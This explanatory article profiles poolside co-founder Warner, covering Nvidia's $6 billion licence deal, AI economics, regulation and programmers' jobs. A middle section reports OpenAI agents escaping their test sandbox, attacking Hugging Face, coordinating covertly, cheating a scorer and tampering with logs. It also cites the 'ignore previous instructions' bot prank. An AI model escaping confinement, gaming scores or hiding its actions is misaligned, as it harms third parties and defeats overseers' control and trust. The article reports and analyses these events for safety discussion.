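According to the investor letter, Nvidia would pay $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory and offer jobs to 109 of poolside's staff. It would also invest $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. The licence is non-exclusive, so poolside can sell the same software to others. Warner and Kant are staying, as is Margarida Garcia, an operations executive. TNW calls Kant the chief executive, but Latent Space had introduced him as co-CEO a month earlier, so it isn't clear whether Warner's role had changed.

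Poolside told its investors that this was "not an acquisition" and not an acquihire, which means buying a company for its staff. Legally that seems right, but Poolside lost most of the people who built its models. Kant had said in July that fewer than 115 people, including him, worked in engineering and research. If nearly all the 109 offers went to that group, almost nobody in it would be left. In similar deals, executives usually left their startups behind. Latent Space called this one a "reverse-execuhire" because the staff left and the founders stayed.

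Nobody outside the two companies seems to know why the licence is worth $6 billion. The Model Factory let fewer than 70 researchers run 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, and it cut the time poolside needed to produce a model from about six months to between five and eight weeks. But Nvidia's rivals can license it too, which should lower the price. The team is probably a large part of what Nvidia wanted, and $6 billion comes to about $55 million for each person on the list. Nvidia planned to have them work on Nemotron, its own family of open-weight models, which also competes with the Chinese ones.

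Nvidia had made two similar deals, paying $20 billion to the chip company Groq and about $900 million to Enfabrica, a hardware startup. TNW notes that this structure can avoid the regulatory review that a purchase may bring. The $6 billion that poolside plans to distribute to its investors by the end of 2027 is more than nine times what the company had raised by June 2025. The $12 billion valuation is weaker evidence of poolside's worth than a price set by an independent buyer would be, because Nvidia was the licensee, the new employer and the investor all at once.

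Poolside attributed its decision to the cost of staying in the race. It believed it could match the frontier models of 2026 with 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s, but that those of 2027 would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude larger". That means well over 100,000 chips, so even the whole first phase of the Texas campus might have been too small. The founders added that money alone would not have been enough, because data-centre space and computing power to rent were also scarce. Warner had described this contest in 2024, and poolside had run short of chips and the power to run them.

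### "A low margin commodity"

The letter also had a new view of where the money in AI would be. Poolside now expected open models to turn human-level intelligence into a commodity, but probably not superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. It divided valuable problems into two kinds. An "intelligence bound" problem, such as writing software, doing the accounts or proving a theorem, needs only more intelligence. An "experiment bound" problem also needs results from the physical world. Poolside's example was cancer, which it thought 100,000 of the world's brightest people would probably never cure without experiments.

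The company predicted that software and other work limited by intelligence would become "a low margin commodity". It expected the larger profits to come from scientific discovery, where a company could own experimental results that its competitors didn't have.

This undermines the commercial side of Warner's argument but not the technical side. In 2024 he said that whoever cracked AI for software would be "one of the most important companies in the world, full stop". Yet the plentiful data and easy automatic checks that make software a good training ground are available to every lab. If they help one company build an excellent programmer, they will help its competitors too, and the price will fall. If poolside's letter is right, a company could also reach AGI as Warner defined it in 2025 and make very little money from it.

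The founders had been moving in this direction since at least March 2025, when Warner was calling intelligence a commodity. That October, Kant compared it to barrels of oil and expected the lasting profits to come from applications for large companies. By August 2026, poolside expected them to come from science.

The distinction between the two kinds of problem is useful but not very sharp. A more intelligent system might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, and programmers often learn whether software is any good only when people start using it. Poolside also had a motive for playing down the value of coding models, because it had just agreed to part with most of the people who built its own. Its record was in software, so it would start almost from scratch in any field that needs a laboratory.

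The founders told investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", and they do not appear to have made it public by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the infrastructure company was building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas and had appointed its own chief executive and chief financial officer.

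## What does Warner say about risk, regulation and programmers' jobs?

Warner talks about AI risk much less than about chips or training methods. He addressed it most directly on Dare to Disrupt in August 2024, when he was poolside's CEO. The host asked how people and AI would get along and who would be "running the show". Warner answered that "the Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one", presumably meaning machines that turn on humanity.

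He gave no reason for this claim. He repeated it, added "no matter what we want to say", and complained that conversations on the subject had become emotional rather than practical. His main objection seems to have been that people were arguing about killer machines and the end of work while ignoring a harm that already existed.

That harm was bots on Twitter, now X. Warner said that AI-driven bots already accounted for most of the nastiest interactions there and that most users didn't know it. As evidence, he cited a well-known prank in which someone replies to an abusive account with "ignore previous instructions" and asks for a poem about butterflies, and the account writes one.

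The prank is good evidence that language models run some of these accounts, but not that they run most of them. People share the exchanges in which the prank works, and an account that ignores the request could belong to a person or to a better-built bot. Even if Warner was right about the bots, that isn't evidence about whether a more capable AI could get out of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

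In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had weakened the safeguards that make them refuse such work. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

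For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

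The agents were pursuing a score, and nothing in these findings suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone, so this was not the Terminator scenario. If Warner meant only that AI will not decide to wipe out humanity, the incident is weak evidence either way.

But many people who worry about losing control of AI fear that a capable system, without being hostile, will pursue an ordinary goal by means its makers would never have allowed. The agents at OpenAI did this when they attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. Warner's own example was about misuse, since he assumed that somebody had "armed" the bots for a purpose. His two categories, science fiction and people misusing bots, leave out the kind of harm the agents did.

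The test was unusual because most programming agents don't work with weakened safeguards on tasks that involve breaking into computers. But the attack was a form of reward hacking, a more ordinary problem that can affect any company that trains models on checkable scores, including poolside. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Warner made his claim two years earlier and does not appear to have revisited it in public.

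### Correct code and tight permissions

Warner says much more about whether software works. On Dare to Disrupt, he called correctness "the single most important challenge" for AI that writes software by itself. He guessed that AI-written code was about 80 percent correct at the time. He expected improvement from better models, faster ways to verify code, and moving companies' pre-release checks into the models.

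An 80 percent success rate per step is far too low for an agent. If a job has ten steps and the agent never notices its mistakes, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent. Real agents catch some of their errors, which is why Warner emphasizes running the code.

Warner's second concern is what agents are allowed to do. In a November 2025 talk with Kant, Warner, by then co-CEO, argued that an agent with access to a data source should not be free to do anything with it. An agent that diagnoses a slow database, for example, may need to read the records but does not need to delete them. During the demonstration, poolside's agent proposed a test command, and the screen showed a button to allow it once.

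Warner didn't explain how poolside would enforce such limits across a large organisation. Approving commands one at a time also gets harder as agents work longer. Kant said in the same talk that he and Warner already had agents working for hours, and expected tasks lasting days. Few people would read every request carefully over that time, so the limits would need to be built in from the start.

The third protection is to let customers run the model themselves, behind their own firewalls. Warner told Bronsdon in May 2025 that poolside didn't need customers' code to improve its models, because it could use reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He was also scornful of people who thought defence contractors should build software from a single thirty-second prompt, saying "I want you nowhere near them". Running the model in-house keeps customers' secrets behind the firewall, but the customer,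 not poolside, then has to notice when an agent misbehaves.

All three are sensible, but they are different from alignment, which is about whether a model pursues what its makers intend. Permissions limit what a model can do, whatever its aims. Tight permissions may keep a badly aligned agent from doing much damage. They also help with well-aligned agents, which can still delete the wrong database by mistake if they have too many permissions.

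The Hugging Face attack shows the value and limits of permissions. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to confine the agents, but they found a hole in it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A network with no outside connection, which poolside offers some customers, would have made the attack much harder. But it would not protect the systems inside the network, and in a defence ministry those may matter most.

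Poolside has published some evidence about its models' behaviour, including how often Laguna S 2.1 misbehaved by looking up existing solutions during coding tests. A broader safety framework would state in advance which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which results would stop a release. It is unclear whether poolside has one, and Warner did not describe one on Dare to Disrupt or in the November talk.

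### Regulation and the July 2026 letters

Warner does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU AI Act, on American state or federal AI bills, or on legal limits for open-weight models.

The European law still matters to poolside if it offers its models in the EU. According to ComplexDiscovery, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers who release weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from two of the four main duties, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

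Laguna S 2.1 is probably below that line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 8 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens, the amount poolside reported for its first Laguna models, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

or about a seventh of the threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which would have to use about six times as much computing as the initial training to make up the difference.

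Poolside as a company took a side on open weights by signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter asks American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. It admits that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in open models more easily.

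The Hugging Face attack supports arguments on both sides of this dispute. The agents had escaped from a company known for closed models, and Hugging Face said it had used an open Chinese model to help contain them because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that nobody can revoke or update open weights after release. If a model with similar hacking skills were already on thousands of private machines, its developer could not withdraw it. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

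The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They were individual employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

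Neither Warner nor anyone else from poolside was on the list that day. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied all 1,134 entries, which list an employer even for anonymous signatories. Willison counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, so someone from poolside may have signed after the copy was made.

Neither this absence nor poolside's signature on the open-weights letter is evidence that Warner opposes pacing. OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed that letter as companies, and hundreds of their employees signed the one about pacing.

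### Who will write the software?

Warner is much more forthcoming about programmers. On Dare to Disrupt he described how their work would change, starting from a time when people wrote every line:

1. **Developer-led, with AI help.** The programmer writes code while the AI completes lines and answers questions. Warner placed the industry here in 2024.
2. **AI-led, with developer help.** The AI does most of the work, and the programmer directs and corrects it.
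3. **Open to anybody.** People with no training describe the software they want, and the AI builds it.

Warner told Tessl that same month that models were useful assistants but not yet autonomous junior developers, and that their answers got worse as a conversation grew longer.

The second stage arrived quickly, at least inside the leading AI companies. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked the company's model, Claude, for suggestions. By July 2026 he no longer wrote code, and gave Claude "high-level instructions" instead. Willison said Anthropic produced 80 percent of its code with its own coding agent. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because its staff make the tool and know it well, but the change there is very close to what Warner predicted.

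Warner expected the number of people who can create software to grow from about 100 million to billions, mostly through simple programs. That seems quite plausible if creating software includes asking a chatbot for a small script, but the forecast is much bolder if it means keeping a program working for years.

More people making software doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for programmers. The number of programmers needed is roughly the amount of software people want divided by how much each programmer can produce. Kant told Bronsdon that software would "grow still a thousand X", but if each programmer also became a thousand times as productive, the number of jobs would stay the same.

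Warner says that developers will not disappear, but that their relationship to the work will change. He expects jobs that consist of clicking through somebody else's business software to go away. He told Dare to Disrupt that programmers who refuse to use AI were already on the way "to obsolescence", apart from a few in specialised niches.

Warner expects basic knowledge, judgment, taste and discernment to remain useful, because somebody has to decide whether the AI's work is good enough. He expects memorising the details of particular programming tools to matter less. He told Tessl that people may not always need to handle source code but would still need to understand the fundamentals of software.

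### An "infinitely patient" senior colleague

Programmers have usually acquired judgment by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Warner said AI could teach them instead, Pringle reports from the London conference in May 2025. He called the systems "the perfect learning environment" for people early in their careers, who would have an "infinitely patient senior person" next to them. A beginner could ask what a codebase does, where to start reading, or why its developers had built it that way and what trade-offs they had made.

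*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) suggests that how much beginners learn depends largely on how they use AI. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a test. The group with AI scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it do the work. Warner's examples are all requests for explanations, so he may be right about what AI can do for a curious beginner, but an employer in a hurry will often reward beginners who let the assistant do the work.

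Beginners also have to get hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment among older developers had held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers of that age had fallen 13 percent in relative terms, even after the economists allowed for changes that affected whole firms.

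AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and beginners tend to suffer most when hiring slows. Controlling for firm-wide changes addresses part of this problem, but not a general shift away from inexperienced staff. The data also end before coding agents were doing as much work as they were by 2026.

Still, the figures are a problem for Warner's optimism. He said that companies could use AI to make their employees more productive or to cut staff, and he preferred the first because it allowed more growth. But a company can do both by giving its experienced programmers better tools and hiring fewer beginners. AI that acts as a patient senior colleague would then mainly help people who already have a job.
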